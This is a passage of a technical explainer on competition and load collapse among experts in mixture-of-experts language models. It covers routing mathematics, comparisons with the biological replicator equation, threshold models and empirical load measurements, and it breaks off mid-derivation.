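# Competition and collapse among the experts of mixture-of-experts models, and its biological comparisons

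## What is an expert, and what do experts compete for?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and only a few of them process each input. A small trained component, the router (older papers say "gating network"), scores the experts for each input to select which ones run. Researchers developed the idea around 1990 on small networks that classified vowels. Many of the largest openly available language models now use it because it lets developers add parameters, the trained numbers that make up a network, with little extra computation per word.

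The experts in a layer compete for training. An expert that the router selects more often learns from more examples, and the router may then select it even more often, until a few experts process nearly all the inputs. Biologists have long studied parts of organisms and members of groups that gain at the expense of the whole, and the mechanisms that restrain them. How experts get their training determines whether they are units of selection in the biologist's sense, and whether the methods engineers use to even out their work resemble the biological restraints.

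### One token's path through the layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer revises the vector, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer normally contains one feed-forward network, and every token passes through all of it. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with N parallel networks, called experts. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) built language and translation models of this kind with up to 137 billion parameters. The experts in each layer had identical architectures but separate weights, as do those in most later designs.

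Take a layer with four experts in which each token goes to k = 2 of them. The router holds one vector of weights for each expert and multiplies the token's vector x by each in turn, which yields four scores, say 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Here it gives routing shares of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. Top-k routing then keeps the two highest and discards the rest. Rescaled to add up to one, the surviving shares become 0.73 and 0.27. Experts 1 and 2 each process the whole of x, experts 3 and 4 do not run at all, and the layer's output is the weighted sum 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x). In general,

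y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the score of expert i and both sums run over the k selected experts only. The model usually adds y to x and passes the result on.

A router can let a set of experts represent functions that a fixed average of them cannot. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in an extreme case where each expert outputs a constant, whatever its input. A fixed average of these experts is also a constant. With a router, enough of them can approximate any continuous function within their range as closely as required, even if k, the number of experts selected for each input, stays fixed. For functions of limited steepness, the bound on the worst error shrinks as the ratio of experts to k grows. With a single input variable, doubling the number of experts while k stays fixed roughly halves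 the bound. The improvement comes from dividing the input space into smaller regions, and an expert that the router never selects adds no region.

Some layers also contain shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores and so do not compete. He and colleagues argue that shared experts mainly serve to capture structure common to all inputs, which the routed experts (the ones the router chooses among) would otherwise each have to learn separately. Shared experts are common but optional. Li (2026) notes in the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 128 experts with eight active per token, does not use them.

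### Tokens as the scarce resource

During training, a loss function measures how badly the model predicted each next token. Back-propagation computes how a small change in each weight would have changed that loss, and gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An expert that did not run had no part in the prediction, so it gets no gradient from the task loss for that token, and its weights don't change. In a layer of the form above, the router's scores for the experts it passed over get no gradient from that token either, so the token gives no evidence on whether expert 3 would have done better than expert 2.

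An expert gets its training signal from the tokens routed to it, and the supply is fixed. If each of the T tokens in a batch is routed to k of the N experts, there are kT places to fill, an average of kT/N per expert, and a place filled by one expert is closed to the others. Experts don't strive for these places. They compete only in the sense that two plants in the same patch of shade compete for light, where more for one leaves less for the other.

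An expert's load is the number or fraction of a batch's tokens that it receives. Its routing share is the probability that the router assigns to it, for one token or averaged over many. The two can differ. Shazeer and colleagues tracked both an expert's load and the sum of its weights over a batch, and observed that one expert may receive a few examples with large weights while another receives many with small ones. The difference matters in practice because load determines how much computation and memory an expert needs, while the weights determine how strongly it affects the output.

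Two numbers summarise how unequal the loads are. The first is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean. The second is the busiest expert's load divided by the mean load. If eight tokens pass through the four-expert layer, they fill sixteen places, so the mean load is four. If the experts receive 7, 5, 3 and 1 tokens, the coefficient of variation is 0.56 and the busiest expert carries 1.75 times the mean. If two experts receive all the tokens (8, 8, 0, 0), the figures are 1 and 2, the highest possible for a layer of this size.

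Neither the ratio of the busiest expert's load to the mean nor the coefficient of variation is sufficient alone. Loads of 5, 5, 5 and 1 and loads of 5, 4, 4 and 3 both have a busiest expert at 1.25 times the mean, but the first set includes an expert close to starvation. The coefficient of variation distinguishes them, at 0.43 for the first set and 0.18 for the second. Engineers worry about the busiest expert because the other devices in a cluster must wait for the device that holds it. The coefficient of variation is more informative about whether some experts have stopped learning, and a count of idle experts is better still. Li cautions that a low coefficient of variation does not prove that the experts have learned different things.

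### Cooperation and competition in 1991

Talk of competing experts is older than top-k routing, and it originally referred to something else. In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, took up the problem that a single network trained on several subtasks learns slowly, because training on one subtask disturbs the weights that serve another. Separate experts should avoid this interference. Earlier systems, however, had trained them on their blended output, with the loss

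E = ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖²,

where d is the desired output, oᵢ is the output of expert i and pᵢ is the weight that the gating network gives it. (All experts ran on every example in these systems.) The error signal that reaches expert i under this loss is proportional to pᵢ(d − Σ pⱼoⱼ). Everything inside the bracket is common to all experts: it is the error that they leave jointly. Each expert learns to cancel whatever remains after the others have contributed, and when one of them changes, the signal to all the others changes too. Jacobs and colleagues called this cooperation, and objected that it tends to end with many experts working on every case.

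Training experts on the error of their blended output can push a single expert away from the target. If the target is 3 and two experts with weights 0.73 and 0.27 output 4 and 1, the blend is 3.19. This is slightly too high, so gradient descent lowers both outputs, and expert 2, already too low at 1, moves further from the target. In his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts*, Hinton uses a picture of this situation to explain why averaging is a poor way to train specialists.

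The remedy was to score each expert separately:

E = Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖².

Now the signal to expert i is proportional to pᵢ(d − oᵢ), so it depends on that expert's own distance from the target. In the example, expert 1 moves down towards 3 and expert 2 moves up towards it. Changes in the other experts can still alter the size of the signal through pᵢ, but not its direction. The gating network shifts weight towards any expert whose squared error is below the weighted average. The squared errors are 1 and 4 and their weighted average is 1.81, so expert 1 gains weight and expert 2 loses it. Under the blended loss, the weight would have moved the other way, because slightly more weight on expert 2 would have brought the blend down to 3.

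Jacobs and colleagues ran their simulations with a sharper version of the competitive loss, E = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²), which weights each expert's training signal by how well it did relative to the rest. In the example, those weights are 0.92 and 0.08. The change was meant to speed up learning early in training, when the gating weights are equal and every expert has a large error. At that stage, the simpler loss adapts the best-fitting expert slowest, because its error is the smallest, whereas the logarithmic loss adapts it fastest.

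On a task with four vowels, mixtures of four or eight very simple experts needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size, and reached the same final accuracy. In every simulation, all but two or three experts ended with weights of practically zero. Nobody treated this as a fault, and Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, saw many idle experts on a harder ten-vowel task and counted the loss of surplus parameters among the reasons their mixtures generalised well. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, found that competition could also sort experts by ability. They trained three experts of different sizes to either identify an object or locate it. In every run, the smallest took over locating, which was the easier task, one of the larger two took over identifying, and the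 other was left over.

Modern language models have gone back to blending expert outputs, using the weighted sum y given above. The training loss is computed from the whole network's prediction, and no term compares each expert's output with a target of its own. If v is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, the gradient with respect to a selected expert's output is gᵢv, so experts 1 and 2 receive the same signal, scaled by 0.73 and 0.27. Ahn and Sentis (2020), in *Nested Mixture of Experts*, call blended mixtures "cooperative" and separately scored ones "competitive". By that standard, a current language model is a cooperative mixture.

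Experts in a modern mixture-of-experts layer compete mainly to be among the top k selected for each token. The selected experts also compete to some extent, because their weights must add up to one, so a larger weight for one reduces the training signal to another. But an expert with a small weight still learns from the token, while an excluded expert learns nothing from it. In the systems of 1991, the loss function rewarded an expert for doing better than the others on a case. In a modern layer, the selected experts improve together, and an excluded expert may fall behind without ever having done worse on the token. This difference matters for comparisons with natural selection, because an expert's high load is not necessarily evidence of high quality.

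### The present scale

The layers have grown far beyond eight experts. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of which are active for each token. Its router differs slightly from the one described above. It first passes each score through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores, and only then rescales. The developers found this more stable. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a larger model from a South Korean government programme, and *Kimi K3* (2026) covers a much larger one from the Chinese company Moonshot.

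| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token (k) | Busiest load over mean, if k experts took every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 256 | 4 | 64 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 256 | 8 | 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 56 |

The last column gives N/k, the maximum inequality in a layer, which was 2 in the four-expert example. Each layer has its own router and experts, so a model contains many separate competitions. Trinity Large has 60 layers. The first six are ordinary, and each of the other 54 has a competition among 256 routed experts. Each router consists of 256 vectors of 3,072 numbers, fewer than 800,000 numbers in all, which determine which of the several billion parameters in its layer are trained on a given token. With perfectly equal loads, each expert would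 process one token in 64, or about 266 billion of the 17 trillion tokens on which Sirovatka and colleagues trained the model. In a fully collapsed layer, four experts would each process all 17 trillion tokens, and the other 252 would process none.

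## Why does an early lead grow?

Without restraint, training tends to push a layer towards the collapsed extreme. Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, ran into this with a small network that classified handwritten digits shifted at random within the image. It had two mixture layers, one on top of the other, with four experts in each. Under plain gradient descent, the experts that did best on the first few examples overpowered the others. Those examples raised the experts' gating weights, larger weights brought more training, and more training raised the weights again. Every expert in this network ran on every image, so the feedback does not depend on top-k routing. (Eigen and colleagues stopped it with a hard constraint on how far an expert's accumulated weight could run ahead of the average.)

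Shazeer and colleagues saw the same self-reinforcing imbalance in much larger networks, where the router tended to settle into giving the same few experts large weights.

The feedback combines two processes. In the router loop, training raises the scores of experts whose outputs reduce the loss. In the expert loop, experts with larger routing shares learn faster. An accidental lead grows only when both processes operate.

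### The two loops under squared error

Suppose a layer should produce a target output d for some input. Expert j outputs Eⱼ, and the layer's output is the sum of all the experts' outputs, each weighted by its routing share pⱼ. The error is R = Σ pⱼEⱼ − d, and the loss is ½‖R‖². *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses this case in detail.

The router loop comes from asking how the loss responds to a score. If expert i had a slightly larger share, the loss would change in proportion to cᵢ = Eᵢ·R, the product of its output with the error. Call this the expert's cost. It is positive when the expert's output points the same way as the error, so that more of it makes matters worse. But one share cannot rise alone. Under softmax, a small increase in the score sᵢ raises pᵢ in proportion to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other share pⱼ in proportion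 to pᵢpⱼ. Adding up these effects gives a change in loss of pᵢ(cᵢ − c̄), where c̄ = Σ pⱼcⱼ is the average cost, weighted by share. Gradient descent moves the score in the opposite direction:

dsᵢ/dt = pᵢ(c̄ − cᵢ).

The expert loop is simpler. As with any blended output, each expert receives the common error scaled by its own share, so

dEᵢ/dt = −η pᵢR,

where η is the experts' learning rate relative to the router's.

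Both rules include the routing share pᵢ as a factor, so an expert with a share of 0.6 receives six times the correction of an expert with a share of 0.1, and its score responds six times as strongly to the same advantage in loss. In a language model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output replaces R, and both formulas keep their form.

An expert's share affects how fast its score changes but not whether it rises or falls, so a lead does not grow automatically. In the earlier example, outputs of 4 and 1 blend to 3.19 against a target of 3. The leading expert's score falls because the loss gradient with respect to its share is higher than the other expert's (0.76 against 0.19).

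Even when two experts are equally good, the two loops give an advantage to the one with the larger share. Suppose both experts output 1 when the target is 3, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The error is −2 and both costs are −2, so the scores do not change at first, but the outputs do. After a small step (η times the elapsed time equal to 0.1), expert 1 outputs 1.12 and expert 2 outputs 1.08. The costs are now −2.12 and −2.05, and the router begins to raise expert 1's score relative to expert 2's. Expert 1 is now better, but only because it started with the larger share. For two experts with identical outputs, the cost gap grows at a rate of η(p₁ − p₂)‖R‖², so it grows fastest when the shares are already unequal and the error is large, as it is early in training.

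Xu and colleagues show that the outcome is different when only the router learns. With the experts frozen, and once the loss has fallen below a certain level, the router moves weight towards the experts whose blend can come closest to the target. If three experts output 4, 2 and 1, the target is 5 and the shares start equal, nearly all the weight ends up on the expert that outputs 4, because its output is closest to the target. When the experts also learn, but slowly, the layer follows nearly the same path for a while. But in the long run the error decays to zero, the router and experts stop learning, and every expert keeps a positive share.

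That limit offers less protection than it seems to. The smallest share that the proof guarantees shrinks exponentially as the experts' learning rate falls. The proof also assumes one fixed target that the experts can eventually match, whereas a language model's error never reaches zero. Top-k routing sets an excluded expert's small share to zero, which stops both loops for that expert.

### Comparison with the replicator equation

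Evolutionary theorists describe competition between types in a population with the replicator equation:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the population in type i, fᵢ is the type's fitness, or reproduction rate, and f̄ is the average fitness. A type that reproduces faster than average spreads at a rate proportional to its current share of the population. If a lower cᵢ counts as higher fitness, so that fᵢ = −cᵢ, the right-hand side becomes pᵢ(c̄ − cᵢ), which is the router's rule.

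The left-hand sides differ. The replicator equation gives the change in a type's share, while the router's rule gives the change in an expert's score, and softmax then has to convert scores into shares. Take two experts with shares p and 1 − p, and let Δ = c₂ − c₁ be the advantage of expert 1. Its score rises at a rate of p(1 − p)Δ and the other's falls at the same rate, so the gap between them grows at 2p(1 − p)Δ. Softmax multiplies this by p(1 − p) once more. The share therefore grows as

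dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ,

against p(1 − p)Δ for the replicator.

| Share of the better expert | Replicator: growth per unit of advantage | Gradient descent on scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0162 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.000196 | 0.02 |

The difference matters most for rare types. In a replicator population, a rare type with a constant advantage grows at a nearly constant percentage rate, which is how a beneficial mutation can spread from a single carrier. An expert's percentage growth, however, shrinks as its share shrinks. A superior expert that has fallen to a share of 1 percent grows at a fiftieth of the replicator's speed, so it has much more difficulty overtaking an established leader.

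With three or more experts, the two rules can even move an expert's share in different directions. In a replicator population, a type of exactly average fitness keeps its share. Now suppose three experts have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and costs of 1, −2 and 0. The average cost is zero, so expert 3 is exactly average and its score doesn't change. Expert 1's score falls as fast as expert 2's rises, but expert 1 counts for twice as much in the softmax total. The total therefore shrinks, and expert 3's share grows even though it has no advantage. Xu and colleagues separate this effect from that of relative advantage in their general formula.

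The factor that distinguishes the router's rule from the replicator equation comes from the training method, not the network. Xu and colleagues note that another optimisation method, entropic mirror descent, would produce replicator dynamics. Developers of language models use neither entropic mirror descent nor plain gradient descent to train routers. Their optimisers rescale each update, which changes the speeds again. The router's rule is therefore related to the replicator equation but is not an instance of it.

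### A two-expert model with a threshold

The squared-loss rules show how an advantage arises but not when it will outweigh the forces that pull the shares back together. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, takes up that question with a much simpler system. Two experts have scores r₁ and r₂. At each step the layer selects one of them at random, with probabilities given by softmax of the scores divided by a temperature T. The selected expert's score goes up by a small amount proportional to a, both scores decay towards zero at a rate γ, and each expert may also receive a constant push. When the steps are small, the randomness averages out, and the score difference z = r₁ − r₂ obeys

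dz/dt = a tanh(z/2T) − γz + h.

The first term is reinforcement. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z/2T), equals the difference between the two routing shares, so the expert that is ahead gains more, and the coefficient a sets how much more. A high temperature T weakens this effect by making the shares less sensitive to the scores. The second term is forgetting, which closes the gap at a rate proportional to its size. The last term, h, is a standing preference that comes from the data or the architecture. It favors expert 1 when positive and expert 2 when negative.

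For a small gap, tanh(z/2T) is close to z/2T, so with h = 0 the gap changes at a rate of (a/2T − γ)z. If a is greater than 2γT, reinforcement outweighs forgetting and even the smallest lead grows. Below that value, any lead fades. The growth eventually stops because the difference between two shares cannot exceed one, while the effect of forgetting keeps increasing with the gap.

With γ = T = 1 and h = 0, the threshold is a = 2. At a = 1.5, the only resting state is equal shares. At a = 2.2, which is 10 percent above the threshold, the shares settle at about 75 and 25 percent, and at a = 3 they settle at about 93 and 7 percent. Nothing in the equation favours either expert, so the initial gap determines which one gets the larger share.

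Above the threshold the layer also has hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Suppose expert 1 holds 93 percent at a = 3, and the standing preference h shifts gradually towards expert 2. Expert 1 still holds about 90 percent at h = −0.2 and about 82 percent at h = −0.4. Just past h = −0.415 this resting state disappears, and the layer jumps to one in which expert 2 holds 96 percent. Returning h to zero does not undo the jump. Expert 1 regains the lead only once h exceeds +0.415. Between those two values, either expert can lead under the same conditions. This range widens quickly as the reinforcement a increases, from a half-width of 0.04 at a = 2.2 to 1.07 at a = 4.

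Kiselev tested these predictions by simulating the underlying random rule, and the simulations reproduced the growing width of the loop. Collapse began at somewhat lower temperatures than the formula gives, because a lead grows very slowly near the threshold and the simulations ran for a limited time. He also trained a small model that sent each input to one of two linear experts. When he imposed a strong enough preference, one expert received almost all the inputs. This hard selection also created regions, absent from the smooth equation, where an unused expert had almost no chance of returning to use.

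Kiselev assumes that an expert's score rises when the layer selects it, whether or not its output helped, and does not derive this reinforcement from a loss. In the squared-loss case, by contrast, an expert's score falls if its loss is above average, however large its share is. The constant a might stand for the combined strength of the two loops early in training, when more training reliably improves an expert. But Kiselev does not estimate a or γ for any language model, so the percentages illustrate how a threshold behaves and do not predict the loads of a real layer.

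His extension to N experts puts the threshold at a = NγT. This comes from linearisation, which is valid only for small departures from equal shares. With four experts and γ = T = 1, the formula gives a threshold of 4. Solving the full equations at a = 3.5 shows that equal shares are stable, but so is a state in which one expert holds about 84 percent and the others about 5 percent each. A small lead would fade in this layer, but a large one would sustain itself, so a layer with many experts may not recover from a bad start even when equal shares are stable against small disturbances.

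### What decides which expert leads

At the start of training, the experts in a layer differ only in their random initial weights. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (2022) theoretically analyses a simplified classification problem in which those weights alone determine what each expert specialises in. The router cannot yet tell the experts apart, and if it sends inputs to the wrong expert, that expert trains on them and the mistake grows. Early data also matters. The leaders that Eigen and colleagues observed were the experts that happened to suit the first few examples. Shazeer and colleagues reduced the influence of the router's starting weights by setting them to zero, so that random noise determined the first selections and the loads began roughly equal.

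An expert's early lead on a few tokens spreads to others because the router is linear. Raising expert i's score for a token x means adding a multiple of x to the expert's weight vector wᵢ in the router, which also raises its score for every other token whose vector points in a similar direction. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, point out that the selected expert's own input weights are also updated along x. Both sets of weights therefore accumulate updates along the same token vectors, although each update may add or subtract, depending on what lowers the loss.

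Trained models show signs of this shared history. Ahrac and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia titles through three open models and found that a selected expert's input weights tended to respond more strongly to a token when the router gave that expert a higher score. In OLMoE, one of the three, this correlation was already present after 5,000 training steps, the earliest point they measured.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the trained router of a one-billion-parameter model with a running average of the vectors that each expert had received. Tokens went to the experts with the most similar averages, with a correction to keep the loads even. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.6 percent, from 15.01 to 15.40. Much of what a router learns can therefore be replaced by a record of what its experts have already processed. This means early assignments can shape later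 ones even when no expert is better than another.

The token vectors can give some experts a lead before any training. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) writes each vector as x = μ + ξ, where μ is a direction common to all tokens and ξ is what distinguishes one token from another. The score of expert i is then the sum of a common part, wᵢ·μ, which is the same for every token, and a varying part, wᵢ·ξ. Suppose that random initial weights give four experts common parts of 1.0, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.9, while the varying parts stay within 0.2 of zero. Under top-2 routing, experts 1 and 2 then receive every token. If the varying parts ranged over several units instead, the router would spread tokens much more widely across the experts. The paper also reports that in five trained models, tokens with similar vectors consistently received similar scores, as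 they must with a linear router.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick apply this reasoning to untrained networks in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*. A randomly initialized router spreads diverse vectors across the experts but sends nearly identical ones to the same few. In a deep transformer, the vectors of different tokens tend to become more similar from layer to layer, so expert usage can be unbalanced in some layers from the start. They propose scaling each layer's contribution by 1/√L in a model with L layers, which keeps the vectors more diverse.

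A recent experiment separates the effect of geometry from that of update size, which is one part of the expert loop. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, compared two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. Under AdamW, long the usual choice, experts that received more tokens also received larger updates (correlation 0.38). Muon, which most leading open mixture-of-experts models now use, gives each expert an update of about the same size however many tokens it receives, and the correlation fell to 0.02. If busy experts became busier because of their larger updates, Muon should have weakened the feedback, and Hernanz expected it to.

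In the first mixture layer the opposite happened. Hernanz's models balanced their loads with expert biases, numbers added to the scores during selection and adjusted after every step. The gap between a layer's largest and smallest biases indicates how strongly the router favours some experts over others. In the first mixture layer this gap averaged 0.194 under Muon and 0.084 under AdamW. Muon had given the vectors entering that layer's router a common direction. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that all point the same way, was about 0.4 under Muon and 0.07 under AdamW. Early in training, the busiest expert received on average four to seven times its fair share, where the maximum possible was eight times.

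Hernanz then subtracted each batch's average vector from the router's input and left the experts' inputs unchanged. In the smaller of his two models, the busiest expert's early load fell from 3.3–4.7 times its fair share to 1.1–1.2 times, and the loss after 3,000 steps barely changed. A common direction in the input was therefore enough to put the same experts ahead on most tokens, and removing it from the router's input prevented that lead.

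This is good evidence that unequal update sizes did not cause the early overload in that layer, but much of the feedback could still operate. A busy expert's update averages over more tokens, so it may be more accurate than an idle expert's even when the two are the same size. Hernanz also suspects that the router's weight vectors moved apart along the common direction because each one learns only from the tokens its own expert receives. He did not test this explanation, which would be a form of the router loop. A common direction is also not the only possible cause of a strong preference. When he used Muon for the routed experts alone, the distance between the biases rose to 0.409 although the cosine similarity was only 0.146. The models were small, with 55 and 108 million active parameters, and each comparison used three random seeds.

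The first layer may also be a special case. Hernanz recounts that when Wang and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter model without balancing, once with each optimiser, Muon kept the loads more even than AdamW in most layers over the first 1,000 steps. In his own runs without biases, Muon's loads were also more even on average across layers, but less even in the first layer. Equalising the experts' updates may therefore weaken the feedback where the token vectors are diverse, and make little difference where a common direction has already determined which experts win.

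The size of the router's first steps also matters. In *Why Routers Freeze*, Dhir, Cevher and Vankadara showed mathematically that as a network's layers become very wide, the standard scaling of initial weights and learning rates makes the router's scores diverge after a single training step. Softmax then gives some experts a share of almost one and others almost zero, so pᵢ(c̄ − cᵢ) is close to zero for all of them and the router almost stops learning. The first step both creates a lead and fixes it in place, leaving no time for it to grow gradually. *Why Routers Freeze* also derives a different scaling that keeps the scores finite, which allows the router to keep learning after the first step.

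## How far does collapse go, and can a neglected expert recover?

At its extreme, the feedback would leave a layer with only k working experts. Collapse was far less complete in the best-known measurement of an unrestrained layer. Shazeer and colleagues trained six copies of a language model with 256 experts, four of them active per token, and varied only the strength of two balancing losses. These are terms added to the training loss that grow as the experts' total weights or loads become unequal. With both switched off, the busiest expert processed about 28 percent of all tokens, compared with an equal share of 1.6 percent. Its load was 17.8 times the mean, where the maximum possible was 64 times.

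The coefficient of variation of the loads was 3.01, as it would be if about 25 experts shared the work equally and the other 231 received none. Perplexity on the test text was 39.8, compared with 35.6 or 35.7 in the five copies with at least one balancing loss. In those five, the busiest expert carried between 1.07 and 1.47 times the mean load.

In the same work, a balanced model with only 32 experts scored 39.7 after the same ten passes through the data, so collapse had cancelled the whole benefit of going from 32 experts to 256, which added about 235 million parameters. A fully collapsed layer would in effect have just four experts, all of them always active. A model built that way scored 45.0, clearly worse than the unbalanced model.

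### Imbalance in current models

The 2017 model had a single mixture layer between two recurrent layers, an older design than the transformer. For *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) trained small, more modern models, transformers based on OLMoE with 16, 32 or 64 experts per layer and an eighth of them active per token. Halfway through the 33,000 training steps, they switched the data entirely to computer code. Over the last 2,000 steps, the busiest expert in the unbalanced models carried 5.4 to 7.4 times the mean load, out of a possible 8, averaged across layers. Between 5 and 24 percent of experts received less than a hundredth of the mean load, and 38 to 56 percent received less than a quarter of it.

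These layers were less collapsed than the first figure suggests. With 64 experts and eight places per token, an expert that processes nearly every token fills only one of the eight places, and the other seven can still go to many different experts. In the 64-expert models, 16 to 24 percent of the experts were dead, compared with the 88 percent that full collapse would have produced.

The unbalanced models also predicted code about as well as the balanced ones, with perplexities of 3.21 to 3.31 against 3.20 to 3.32. This is possibly because an expert used for almost every token acts as a shared expert. The comparison is weak because Hou and Yurtsever ran each unbalanced model with a single random seed and tested it on one narrow kind of text. Still, it shows that heavy imbalance does not always hurt performance as much as it did in 2017.

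Balance also depends on the data. In a second experiment, Hou and Yurtsever continued training the released OLMoE model but dropped the balancing loss its developers had used. On text like that of OLMoE's last original training stage, the busiest expert carried 2.1 times the mean load. Its load rose to 6.8 times the mean after a switch to code.

Finished models show the same sensitivity. In *TopoEP*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded the loads in all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 128 experts per layer and eight active per token. The busiest expert averaged 7.3 times the mean load on mathematics problems and 7.1 times on code, with peaks of 12.9 and 8.9. These loads don't show that any experts are dead, because an expert that is idle on mathematics may be busy on other text. The busiest experts also varied, with 16 to 20 percent of the top eight in a layer changing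 from one small batch to the next.

Mixed training data and active balancing give much lower figures. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) covers a 120-billion-parameter model with 460 experts, 12 of them active per token. At step 4,000, where the paper's balance record ends, no expert was dead and the busiest received about half a percent of all assignments, or 2.3 times the mean. Load looks even more balanced when measured by device, because each device holds several experts whose loads partly average out. *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (2026) reports that in a typical layer of DeepSeek V3, the busiest device carried 1.38 times the mean load when the experts were spread over 8 devices and 2.13 times over 32.

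| Measurement | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Busiest load over mean | Maximum possible | Tokens passing through the busiest expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer and colleagues, no balancing | 256 | 4 | 17.8 | 64 | 28% |
| Shazeer and colleagues, both losses at 0.1 | 256 | 4 | 1.14 | 64 | 2% |
| Hou and Yurtsever, no balancing | 64 | 8 | 7.1–7.4 | 8 | 89–92% |
| Zhu and colleagues, mathematics or code | 128 | 8 | 7.1–7.3 | 16 | 44–46% |
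| *Reversible Foundations*, with balancing | 460 | 12 | about 2.3 | 38 | about 6% |

A balancing loss does not rule out collapse. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the worst ratio of the busiest expert's load to the mean load rose from 2.75 to 6.32 while the balancing loss fell by 12 percent. The model's predictions got worse over the same period, but the total training loss still fell from 4.82 to 4.59 because the balancing term dropped by more than the prediction loss rose. A balancing loss of this kind depends partly on routing shares, which can shift without evening out the loads. Tao and colleagues call this failure "token gerrymandering". They observed it in only one run, so its frequency is unknown, but it shows that engineers need to measure balance by counting tokens rather than by relying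 on the balancing loss.

### Failures that load figures miss

A layer can waste most of its capacity even when a correct count of tokens per expert looks healthy. Li, Jin and colleagues found signs of this in a model of about 50 billion parameters with 512 experts per layer, eight of them active per token. In the early layers, the router's highest score for a token was often barely above its eighth highest, so the selected experts were almost interchangeable with the next few in the ranking. Such experts can each receive a fair number of tokens and still learn much the same thing. In the later layers, the greater danger was the more familiar problem of tokens concentrating on a few experts.

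"Collapse" has another meaning in this literature, which concerns the token vectors. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, point out that training can change the router's score for expert j, wⱼ·x, by changing the token's vector x through the layers below as well as by changing wⱼ. The part of the training signal that reaches x through the router always has the form

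c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c_N w_N,

where the numbers cⱼ depend on the routing shares and the loss. This part can therefore move x only along the experts' own vectors. In Trinity Large, it would be confined to at most 256 of 3,072 dimensions. It also tends to pull tokens that go to the same expert closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart.

Chi and colleagues trained their models with a balancing loss, so even loads do not prevent this pull, but the researchers expect it to do more harm when one expert dominates. The argument covers only part of the training signal. The part that passes through the expert's own computation can move x in other directions, so the token vectors need not end up in the smaller space. As a remedy, Chi and colleagues had the router compare tokens and experts in a space of 16 dimensions, with all vectors scaled to the same length. Perplexity fell from 19.02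 to 18.72, and the average score on seven multilingual benchmarks rose from 63.8 to 65.3. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) treats concentrated loads, weak router preferences and the collapse of token vectors as separate problems.

A third kind of failure affects the experts' weights. In a technical post, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a 60-billion-parameter model with 768 routed experts and one shared expert per layer. In the lowest mixture-of-experts layers, the routed experts' weights shrank to less than a tenth of their initial overall size. Losses kept falling normally, and the load figures showed no distinctive sign of the problem. Yet disabling every routed expert in an affected layer barely changed the model's quality.

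These experts received tokens but almost no gradient. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, divides each weight's average gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradients are consistently around 10⁻¹⁰, the constant dominates the sum and the update is about 1 percent of its normal size. Meanwhile, AdamW's weight decay still shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Reducing the constant to 10⁻¹², or switching to the Muon optimiser, kept the weights from shrinking. Scores on downstream tasks did not improve to match, however, so an expert can have weights of normal size and still contribute little.

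This is a different kind of competition, because all the routed experts in the layer declined together and none gained from the others' decline. The rest of the network, including the shared expert and the later layers, had learned to work without them. Jin and colleagues also report signs of collapsed layers in several open models, including Qwen3.5 and MiMo-v2.5-pro.

### Why a tiny share regrows slowly

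Suppose conditions change and a neglected expert becomes the better one. The two-expert rule derived earlier, dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ, gives the time it needs to regain a larger share. Xu and colleagues obtain it by integrating the rule from the starting share a to the target share b:

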